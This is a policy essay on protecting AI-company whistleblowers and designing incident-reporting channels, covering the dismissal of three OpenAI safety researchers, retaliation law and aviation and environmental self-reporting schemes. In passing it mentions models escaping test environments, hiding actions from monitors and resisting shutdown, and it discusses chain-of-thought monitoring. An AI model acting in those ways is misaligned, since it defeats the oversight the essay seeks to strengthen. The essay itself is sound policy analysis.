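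Coxon's case is weak evidence about whether protection works, because he resigned before he spoke and Anthropic is not publicly known to have acted against him. His main warning was also an opinion about where the whole industry is heading, which an employee can usually give without revealing company secrets. Officials can't do much with an opinion like that. They can do far more with a fact about a particular model or test environment, but such facts are usually confidential, so the most useful warnings are often the riskiest for employees to give.

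### The October 2026 dismissals

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Mikita Balesni also worked on. Jasmine Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told the Journal that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends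 firing AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say publicly what information was involved or who had received it.

Most of what outsiders know about the individual allegations comes from the researchers' social media posts and their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| | Alleged breach, as far as it is public | The researcher's answer | Records that could help settle it |
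|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | The written rules at the time, and his managers' instructions |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests, access logs and her report |
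| Balesni | Not clear, though the letter defends his sharing of material with outsiders | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details first | The material, and what his managers approved |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

Much of the dispute concerns chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a program can read that text for signs of a dangerous plan. Monitoring becomes less useful if developers build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Korbak had been studying why it worked less well on Astra-class models, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree on limits.

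On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra. The three deny leaking it and say they don't know who did. They say they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to reach an agreement between companies. That is plausible, although a person can leak something and regret the result. Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised this with them.

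On 22 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said using it was not the only reason for the firings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that they denied wrongdoing.

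OpenAI had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Model designs are very valuable to rivals, and a company can't check what its staff have sent in disappearing messages. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers.

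It is odd that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers together, since they describe conduct as different as leaving an email open by mistake and talking with an evaluator. The Signal chats might connect the cases, which would help OpenAI's case if the chats contained model designs. Or the connection might be the researchers' work on safety, as Balesni believes. Neither explanation is clearly better without the messages.

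### METR's part in the case

OpenAI had good reasons to value METR's work and to resent it. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in. OpenAI pointed to METR's work when it answered questions from Representative Greg Casar on 31 August, as Casar (2026) noted in his reply, so the information Korbak gave METR could influence what Congress learned. METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks that summer, and METR reported vulnerabilities in it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR had not checked this.

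The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company. That counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted to get rid of METR, but a company can welcome an evaluator and still want to control which employees talk to it and what they say.

None of the three is publicly known to have sued or filed an official complaint. California generally allows three years to sue under its main whistleblower statute, so they have time.

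### Whether an evaluator is a protected recipient

If Korbak lost his job only because of what he told METR, California's whistleblower laws probably don't help him, because they don't list evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Section 1102.5 applies even when reporting is part of an employee's job, so it wouldn't count against him if talking to METR was part of his. But that wouldn't make METR a protected recipient.

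He could argue that OpenAI had made METR part of its internal investigation, and that telling METR was therefore like telling a colleague with the power to investigate. This argument fits the law's purpose quite well but its wording less well, because the law refers to another employee, and METR's value depends on its staff not being OpenAI employees.

Korbak could also argue that OpenAI expected the information to reach the government through METR. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone it believes may disclose information to a government agency. Korbak would need evidence that OpenAI believed this, and he would still need reasonable cause to think the information revealed a breach of law. Nobody has said publicly that he gave METR such information.

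The best claim for any of the three would probably begin with something they told a manager. Safety researchers routinely report problems internally, and some of those reports may qualify for protection. OpenAI would then cite the conversations with METR in its defence, as its reason for the dismissal.

### Enforcing a rule or punishing a warning

A company may enforce its confidentiality rules against safety researchers as it does against anyone else. The best evidence of its motive is usually how it treats people who break the same rule for other reasons. Dismissing a researcher for using Signal looks like enforcement if OpenAI has also dismissed salespeople for using it with customers, but retaliation is more likely if half the company uses Signal and only safety researchers lose their jobs over it. OpenAI has the records that would show this, and a court could order it to hand them over.

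It also matters whether the rule existed when the employee acted. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". OpenAI calls the policies clear. It could support this by publishing the policy, with its date, without revealing any of the information it says the researchers mishandled.

The reason for the investigation is harder to establish. Searching someone's phone and email will often turn up a breach, because almost everyone breaks a minor rule sometimes. If OpenAI was looking for the source of the Astra leak and searched everyone who knew about the technique, the search was fair. If it searched only people who had been frank with METR, finding a breach would do little to rebut a charge of retaliation.

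The timing of a dismissal is weaker evidence of retaliation when a safety researcher raises concerns regularly. A dismissal a week after a complaint looks suspicious if the employee rarely complains. California law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut this. But a researcher who raises a concern every month is always within 90 days of the last one, so any dismissal, fair or unfair, will look suspicious.

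### How burden-shifting works

Courts deal with the lack of direct evidence by moving the burden of proof between the two sides. In many American employment cases they follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973):

1. The employee shows facts that suggest an unlawful motive.
2. The employer states a lawful reason. It must offer some evidence for it, but doesn't have to prove that it was the real one.
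3. The employee must prove that the stated reason is a pretext.

An employer that can point to a genuine breach of the rules has a good chance of winning at the third step. Many whistleblower laws instead use the contributing-factor rule, which makes it easier for the employee to win. In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), a sales manager at PPG, a paint company, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. PPG said it had dismissed him for poor sales. The California Supreme Court held that the contributing-factor rule applied, so he did not have to prove that PPG's stated reason was a pretext.

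The difference can decide a close case. Suppose a jury believes that an engineer's warning contributed to her dismissal, but sees a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for sharing a confidential file. If the company only has to show that it more likely than not would have dismissed her anyway, it wins. Under the contributing-factor rule, it loses because it must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which judges often describe as evidence that makes a claim highly probable.

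Whistleblower cases can take many years even under a rule that favors the employee. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a researcher at the bank, in 2012, after he complained of pressure to slant his reports. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove the bank had meant to retaliate. But in 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, an appeals court threw out his jury verdict for a second time because of the judge's instructions to the jury, and ordered a new trial.

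Most employees who used the same law did worse. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided, and 6.5% of those that went on to an administrative judge. Some of the employees who lost surely had weak claims, and these figures don't count settlements as wins. But Moberly found that officials often rejected claims because the law did not cover the employee or the report, so they never applied its generous rules of proof. A claim based on reporting a concern to METR could fail in the same way.

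### What whistleblowers find, and what it costs them

Research on other industries suggests that employees find much that official watchdogs miss. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show the share of all fraud that employees detect.

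Employees seem to report more problems when retaliation would cost them less money. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares American states that raised unemployment benefits at different times. Higher benefits make losing a job less frightening. After a state raised benefits, its employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the government than employees elsewhere did. This is better evidence than a comparison of people who spoke up with people who didn't, because those groups may differ in many other ways. However, a state may also change other policies when it raises benefits.

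The lesson about money probably applies to AI employees, but unemployment benefits would do little to protect them. California's benefit has long been capped at $450 a week, or $11,700 over the usual 26 weeks. That is about 3% of a year's pay for an engineer who earns $400,000, and it doesn't replace unvested shares.

### Rewards and false reports

Some laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the American government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Health-care companies are especially likely to face these claims because the government pays so many medical bills. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed 41% of the health-care frauds in their sample but only 14% of the other frauds, which suggests that the money matters. They found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

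Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so a later study is more convincing. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court decisions that made such suits easier to bring in some parts of the country. Employees there filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the extra suits had mostly been worthless, those shares should have fallen.

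*Whistle-Blower Protection* (2020), by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, describes a laboratory experiment in which people played employers, employees and prosecutors. When the rules protected any employee who claimed to believe that the employer had done wrong, true and false reports both increased, because employees who expected to be fired could keep their jobs by making a report. Prosecutors then investigated less often, which weakened the deterrent against wrongdoing. The problem was smaller when employees needed facts to qualify for protection. The players risked small sums, not their careers, so the experiment shows how false reports could do damage but not how common they would be in real workplaces.

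Most of the laws and bills for AI employees require reasonable belief rather than proof. Requiring proof would silence people whose evidence is good but incomplete, as it is in most early warnings. Officials can limit the damage from false reports by asking for details they can check. For example, they can quickly check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, but not whether a company is reckless.

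Rewards for whistleblowers would be hard to adapt to AI. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, ABC News reported. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, says whistleblowers should be "protected, rewarded and heard". But a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share, and even when there is a fine, a share of it may be too small to persuade an employee to speak up. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The top share in the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme is 30%, which would come to $300,000. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year would be better off financially keeping quiet and keeping the job. A share of a larger fine might change that, but it could also tempt an employee to let a small violation grow before reporting it. A fixed payment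 for a warning that officials confirm would avoid both problems.

### A small profession

AI specialists have more to lose than most whistleblowers in these studies, because few companies train frontier models. An accountant who loses a job for reporting fraud can apply to thousands of other firms, but someone who knows how to train the largest models has perhaps half a dozen possible employers in the United States, whose managers often know one another.

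The field's small size also offers some protection. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. People with that experience can look for work at evaluators, research groups and government institutes, some of which might admire a person who spoke up. These jobs pay less, though, and a foreign engineer may not have time to find one before a visa runs out. Because researchers move between these organisations, they also have friends at the ones that check their employer, so a company may struggle to tell a leak from a conversation between former colleagues.

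Since anonymity gives specialists little protection, they have to trust whoever receives their report. Open letters are only a rough measure of that trust. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter saying that the industry should be able to slow down, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. Two years earlier, every OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter had withheld their name. Views about AI risk changed a lot between the two letters, but the 2026 letter was also much easier to sign, because it was a general statement about risk that employers supported rather than a complaint about them.

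A survey could measure trust directly, but the result would depend heavily on who answered. Employees who fear exposure are the least likely to answer a survey from their company, so it would probably make the company's reporting channels look better than they are. A campaign group that recruited respondents through its own contacts would probably make them look worse than they are. An outside body could reduce both errors by inviting a random sample of staff, withholding their answers from the employer and asking which channel each person would use to report a specific danger.

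## How governments can keep receiving warnings

People deciding whether to report a danger want to know who will read the report and what the reader can do to them. Governments can change both with four tools.

- A duty to report makes silence illegal. It helps a company that would like to be candid but fears losing ground to a quieter rival, because the rival has to report too.
- Confidentiality limits who learns of the report. The company then has less reason to fear that customers, attackers or competitors will read it.
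- A use limit stops officials from using the information in a report to punish whoever gave it, with stated exceptions. It removes the fear of supplying the evidence for one's own fine.
- Separation puts the people who receive reports in a different body from the people who punish. It makes the other promises easier to believe, since an office that can't fine anyone gains little by breaking them.

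A duty to report can backfire if a government uses it alone, because a developer that suffers serious consequences for every danger it reports may stop looking for dangers.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to other airlines.

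The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports. NASA knows a lot about aviation and has no power to punish a pilot. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way since 1976:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
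2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it on to the authorities with the sender's name.
3. Analysts with aviation experience read the other reports and may telephone the sender with questions. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or the airport without saying who reported it.
4. NASA removes the name and other identifying details. It returns the part of the form that carries the name to the sender, stamped with the date as proof of reporting.
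5. The anonymous version can then go into a database that anyone can search.

The sender gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report in an enforcement case, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, such as from radar records. It can then record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot sent the report within 10 days;
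- the mistake was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

A pilot with a recent violation no longer gets relief from penalties, but the FAA still can't use the report as evidence, so even a careless pilot has little to lose by reporting again.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says it has never revealed a sender's identity. Removing names works because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports. It would work badly for AI companies because only a few train frontier models, so a description of what a model can do may identify its developer. Officials who learn that a model can help someone make a pathogen also need to know which model it is.

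The aviation scheme is a better guide for handling near misses, such as when models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. Every developer could learn from a shared database how the escapes happened without learning which companies were involved, as long as the descriptions were fairly general.

### An investigator that cannot punish

A voluntary reporting scheme receives only what people choose to send it. The National Transportation Safety Board doesn't have to rely on goodwill when it investigates a plane crash. It can inspect the wreckage, demand records and subpoena witnesses. But it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Federal law bars the use of the Board's conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

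The United States has no such investigator for frontier AI. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI limited the period and subjects they could examine. A body with the Board's powers could have demanded the records from May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the warning signs.

Bills in Congress would supply parts of this arrangement. The AI Kill Switch Act includes subpoena powers, but gives them to the same department that could fine the company and shut down its model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would create an office to receive incident reports, but would not give it subpoena power. That office could order the largest developers to undergo an extra outside assessment after an incident, which would help, although the developer would choose and pay the assessor.

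### Evidence from other self-reporting schemes

In 2001, Denmark changed its aviation law to require staff to report incidents. The reports were confidential, and authorities could not punish people for what they reported, except in cases such as gross negligence. The country's air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before (Nørbjerg, 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*).

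Most of the increase must have come from incidents that people would previously have kept to themselves, because Danish controllers can't have become 65 times more careless in a year. But Denmark introduced the duty, confidentiality and the use limit together, so the figures can't show which of them mattered most. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy is a closer parallel for AI developers because it applies to companies. To qualify, a company that finds its own violation must normally disclose it within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company found the violation through a systematic search, the agency waives the entire punitive part of the fine. Otherwise, the agency can cut that part by 75%. It can still take back any money the company made by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and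 those that caused serious harm.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both leniency and the threat of discovery seem to encourage reports. But regulators don't choose their targets at random, and facilities they have just inspected may be more likely to disclose because they have more violations.

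Toffel and Short (2011) then examined, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, whether the facilities that disclosed were policing themselves properly. They found that these facilities later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement effort away from them, and the results suggest this was deserved. Some managers may have decided to clean up first and disclosed as part of that effort, so disclosure may not have caused the improvement.

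*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reached a less favorable conclusion after comparing the violations that companies disclosed with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. An AI reporting office could have the same problem if developers reported dozens of narrow jailbreaks but withheld the one that worried them. The office should judge its success by how serious the reported problems are, since a large number of reports could be a bad sign.

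In 1993 the US Justice Department started guaranteeing leniency to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) used 20 years of cases to estimate that leniency raised the rate at which the government detected cartels by 62% and cut the rate at which companies formed them by 59%. Both estimates depend on a model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels.

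Leniency for cartel members who confess works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that alone knows about a danger has no such fear, so leniency would probably achieve less. If an outside evaluator also knew about the danger, the developer would have some reason to fear that the evaluator would report it first.

### Whether officials could use an AI report against the developer

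The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Nathaniel Moran, has the strongest use limit of the main American proposals. The table compares it with two other bills and with the laws in force in California and the EU.

| Rule | What the developer reports, and when | Who receives it | Could it lead to a restriction? | Could it lead to a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A critical safety incident, within 72 hours | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who ask | Yes | Yes, if it reveals a breach of the Act |
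| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Yes | Yes, if it reveals a breach of the Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities, within 7 days | Commerce Department | Yes, to reduce a risk | Only for breaking the reporting rules |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Not under SB 53, but the state may pass it to federal officials | Yes, if it reveals a breach of the law |
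| EU AI Act | A serious incident, "without undue delay" | AI Office and national authorities | Yes | Yes, if it reveals a breach of the Act |

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the 72-hour reporting period would start when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The Commerce Department would have to set up a confidential reporting channel that members of the public could also use, and limit access to the reports to staff who need them.

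The bill doesn't fully protect the confidentiality of incident reports. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive them, so dozens of offices might hold copies. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from freedom of information requests but doesn't exempt incident reports, so Commerce would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to withhold them.

The bill also does not limit how the government can use reports. A large developer would have to follow its own published safety framework or face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If it had promised in that framework to keep its test environments isolated, a report that a model had escaped might prove a breach. The attorneys general who received the report could sue for the fine, and Commerce could use the report as grounds for an emergency order.

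The Kill Switch Act would have one official, the secretary of homeland security, receive the report, investigate it, order the shutdown and set any fine. The bill's credit for voluntary disclosure can reduce only fines for breaking the Act. A developer whose model had resisted a shutdown command may not have broken any rule, in which case the credit would not help.

Moran's reporting bill covers much more than the other two. A developer would have to report a model ability that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, even if no incident had occurred. It would also have to report a serious near miss in which only luck prevented harm. Under this bill, Anthropic would probably have had to report what Mythos could do, but the FRONTIER Act does not count an ability alone as an incident.

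In return, nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. These limits would follow the report to any other agency that received it. But the bill has three exceptions:

- officials can use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety;
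- they can use it to enforce the reporting duty itself;
- anyone can still hold the developer liable by using information obtained independently of the report.

The first exception matters most. Suspending a model is one way to reduce a risk, so Commerce could probably send an export-control letter the day after it receives a report. Governments need some exception of this kind so they can act on dangers, but this one doesn't require a proportionate response, and it leaves developers exposed to suspension, which is likely the penalty they fear most.

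Moran also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer whose model hid its actions from a monitoring system might have to report the event to both Commerce and Homeland Security. Only Commerce would be limited in how it could use the report, so the first bill would give the developer very little protection. To fix this, Congress would need to attach the same limit to every compulsory report of the same event.

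California keeps reports out of its public records but doesn't limit how officials use them. The Office of Emergency Services can't fine anyone, which provides some separation between reporting and enforcement, but it may pass a report to the attorney general, who can.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some serious harms to health or property. The AI Office must protect confidential information, but the Act has no general rule against using a report to support a fine or a demand for changes. Many serious incidents involve no breach of the Act, so developers with good safeguards have less to fear from reporting than those that have neglected them. It is reasonable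 for negligent developers to face a greater risk of fines, but that risk may discourage the worst of them from reporting.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

All these duties depend on a developer noticing a danger and admitting it. An outside evaluator working inside the company might see dangers that the developer misses or doesn't admit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from this kind of work, but its argument is sound, because a laboratory that receives only the final model can't see how staff respond to an alert.

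In October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Redactions removed the bulk of the most informative evidence from METR's November assessment. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, on narrower terms.

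OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Their assignments are short and specific. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

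Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything and the assessors are good. Both points are fair, because a six-week review can find a weakness in a company's tests but won't help with a danger that appears after the review ends.

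Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If an evaluator can't disclose these, readers can't tell whether it looked everywhere and found nothing or whether the company kept it away from the problem.

Publishing findings is too slow in an emergency, though. If an evaluator discovers that agents are attacking another company, a government needs to know that day, and the evaluator can't spend a week negotiating redactions first. Contracts should let evaluators tell a named government office about an urgent danger immediately, whatever they later agree to publish.

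The FRONTIER Act would make this a duty for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed assessor, and the assessor would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of identifying it.

The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which would give the assessor a reason to please the developer. The bill addresses this well. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. An assessor that kept quiet about a weakness would therefore risk its whole business, not just one contract.

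### Antitrust relief for warnings between companies

A flaw in one company's model often exists in others, so a developer may want to warn its competitors as well as the government. It may also be willing to delay a dangerous model if its rivals delay theirs. Lawyers worry that either step could violate American antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it would clearly benefit the public.

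The best evidence for this concerns distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He said antitrust worries had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it at all.

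Companies naturally like laws that shield them from antitrust suits, and the article recommends a bill that its authors helped to develop. Some cooperation is already possible, since Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a severity scale for jailbreaks. But an agreement to delay releases is legally much riskier than a shared scale, so the case for antitrust relief is stronger for such agreements.

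The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or S. 5105, would give companies a defence for exchanging information about serious AI security risks. The defence would also cover agreements to delay or limit a model, provided the companies first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in July.

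A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This makes it harder to disguise a plan to keep prices high as a safety measure. But the company would have to prove this after being sued, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against the agreement. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase security risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

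Relief of this kind would make a warning less damaging to the developer that gives it, because a developer that found a danger could slow down without losing its lead to the others in the agreement. More companies would also learn of the danger, and any of them might tell the government.

The bill would let the Justice Department use the notice only in deciding whether to seek an injunction against the companies. Read literally, this limit would stop the department from telling Commerce that several developers had found a danger serious enough to make them all pause. Congress could fix this by letting the department pass the notice to a safety office, with limits on how the office may use it.

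### One reporting channel, worked through a case

A better channel would combine these tools. Congress would create a small office that receives reports and tests models but can't fine or restrict anyone. Only the commerce secretary could suspend a model. The office could give the secretary the information needed to deal with a danger, and the secretary could use it to protect the public but not to punish the developer.

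Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that a jailbreak gets its hosted model to guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer immediately turns on a crude filter that blocks every question about laboratory biology. By day 3 it must report the danger, how it discovered the problem and what it has done so far.

By day 6 the office's testers have repeated the jailbreak, confirmed that the crude filter stops it, and tried the same method on rival models. They give the developer until day 20 to build a more precise filter. Until then, students and researchers can't use the model for biology, but everyone else can use it normally.

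In the good outcome, the new filter is ready on day 15. The testers fail to get past it, the company restores the biology answers, and nobody pays a fine. A few months later, the office publishes a short account that leaves out the company's name and the method.

In the bad outcome, the testers still get past the new filter in 3 of 20 attempts on day 20. The secretary can then order the developer to keep the crude filter on. To suspend the whole model, the secretary would have to find in writing that:

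- the model gives real help towards a specific, serious harm;
- tests show that neither filter reliably prevents it;
- suspension would make the harm less likely, given what other available models can do;
- no narrower measure would work in time.

The order would state what the developer must do to get the model back, and it would be subject to the 14-day limit and immediate court review proposed earlier for emergency orders. If the crude filter had failed on day 1, the secretary could have made these findings then, on whatever evidence was available. The developer would get time to repair the model only while a temporary measure was containing the danger.

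### Concealment

In a hypothetical case, blocking the biology answers costs the developer $2 million a day for 15 days and the repair costs $10 million, so reporting costs $40 million. In the earlier example, silence carried a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 billion, or $200 million on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper than silence as long as the chance of discovery is above 2%. The channel still needs inspectors, evaluators and employees who can expose what a developer hides, to keep the chance above that level.

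A developer might also report a small problem to look cooperative while hiding a large one. The use limit should therefore protect only what the developer discloses, and a knowingly false or incomplete report should lose all protection. Some companies might put every embarrassing document into a report so that no court could use it. Moran's bill sensibly protects only the report and material created solely to prepare it, so test results and emails that existed beforehand remain available as evidence.

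### Carelessness

Leniency can make companies careless. The Environmental Protection Agency limits this by refusing leniency for repeated violations, but a company that no longer qualifies then has a reason to hide its next violation.

The aviation rule is better because it separates the two protections. Under a similar rule for AI, officials could never use a report to fine the developer. If they proved a violation from other evidence, they would waive the fine only if the developer had reported promptly, had not been reckless and had no similar violation in the previous five years. A reckless developer would not qualify for the waiver, but reporting would still not hurt it. Officials could also recover any profit the developer made by skipping a required safeguard, as the environmental policy allows.

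### Leaks

An office that holds descriptions of unrepaired dangers is an attractive target for spies. A leak would also hurt the developer. A one-in-ten chance of a leak that cost it $500 million would raise the average cost of reporting from $40 million to $90 million. That is still less than the $200 million average cost of silence, but the developer would now report only if the chance of discovery were above 4.5%.

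The office can reduce the damage by collecting less information. It needs to know what the model can do and whether the filter works, but its testers can study the jailbreak on the developer's machines and leave the instructions there. Officials elsewhere need even less. Moran's bill would require the commerce secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing serious risk. They should learn that the danger exists and how the government is responding, but they don't need to know how to reproduce it.

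### A hostile administration

The channel is weakest when officials want to hurt the company for other reasons. They might read a report, look for the same facts elsewhere and then say they had found them independently. Moran's bill doesn't say who would have to prove whether they had. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that if prosecutors charge a witness who was forced to testify under a grant of immunity, they must prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony. Congress could place the same burden on any official who penalised a developer after it had reported.

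A dated copy of each report would help a court apply that rule. The office could send one under seal to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, so that the administration couldn't alter or lose the only record of what it had learned and when.

A determined president may be able to undo this separation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, was established by executive order, not by statute. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies. A statute would make the new office harder to abolish, but a president could probably still replace its head with someone more compliant. The written findings and court review would then matter more than the office's independence, because they would bind the secretary no matter who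 ran the office.

Officials can also punish a company without regulating it. Moran's use limit forbids governments to use a report to "regulate" a developer or bring an enforcement action, but it may not cover a decision to stop buying the developer's products. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much a company can lose that way. Congress could extend the limit to government contracts while still letting an agency stop using the model that the report showed to be dangerous. Informal pressure, such as an angry telephone call from an official, would be much harder to prohibit.
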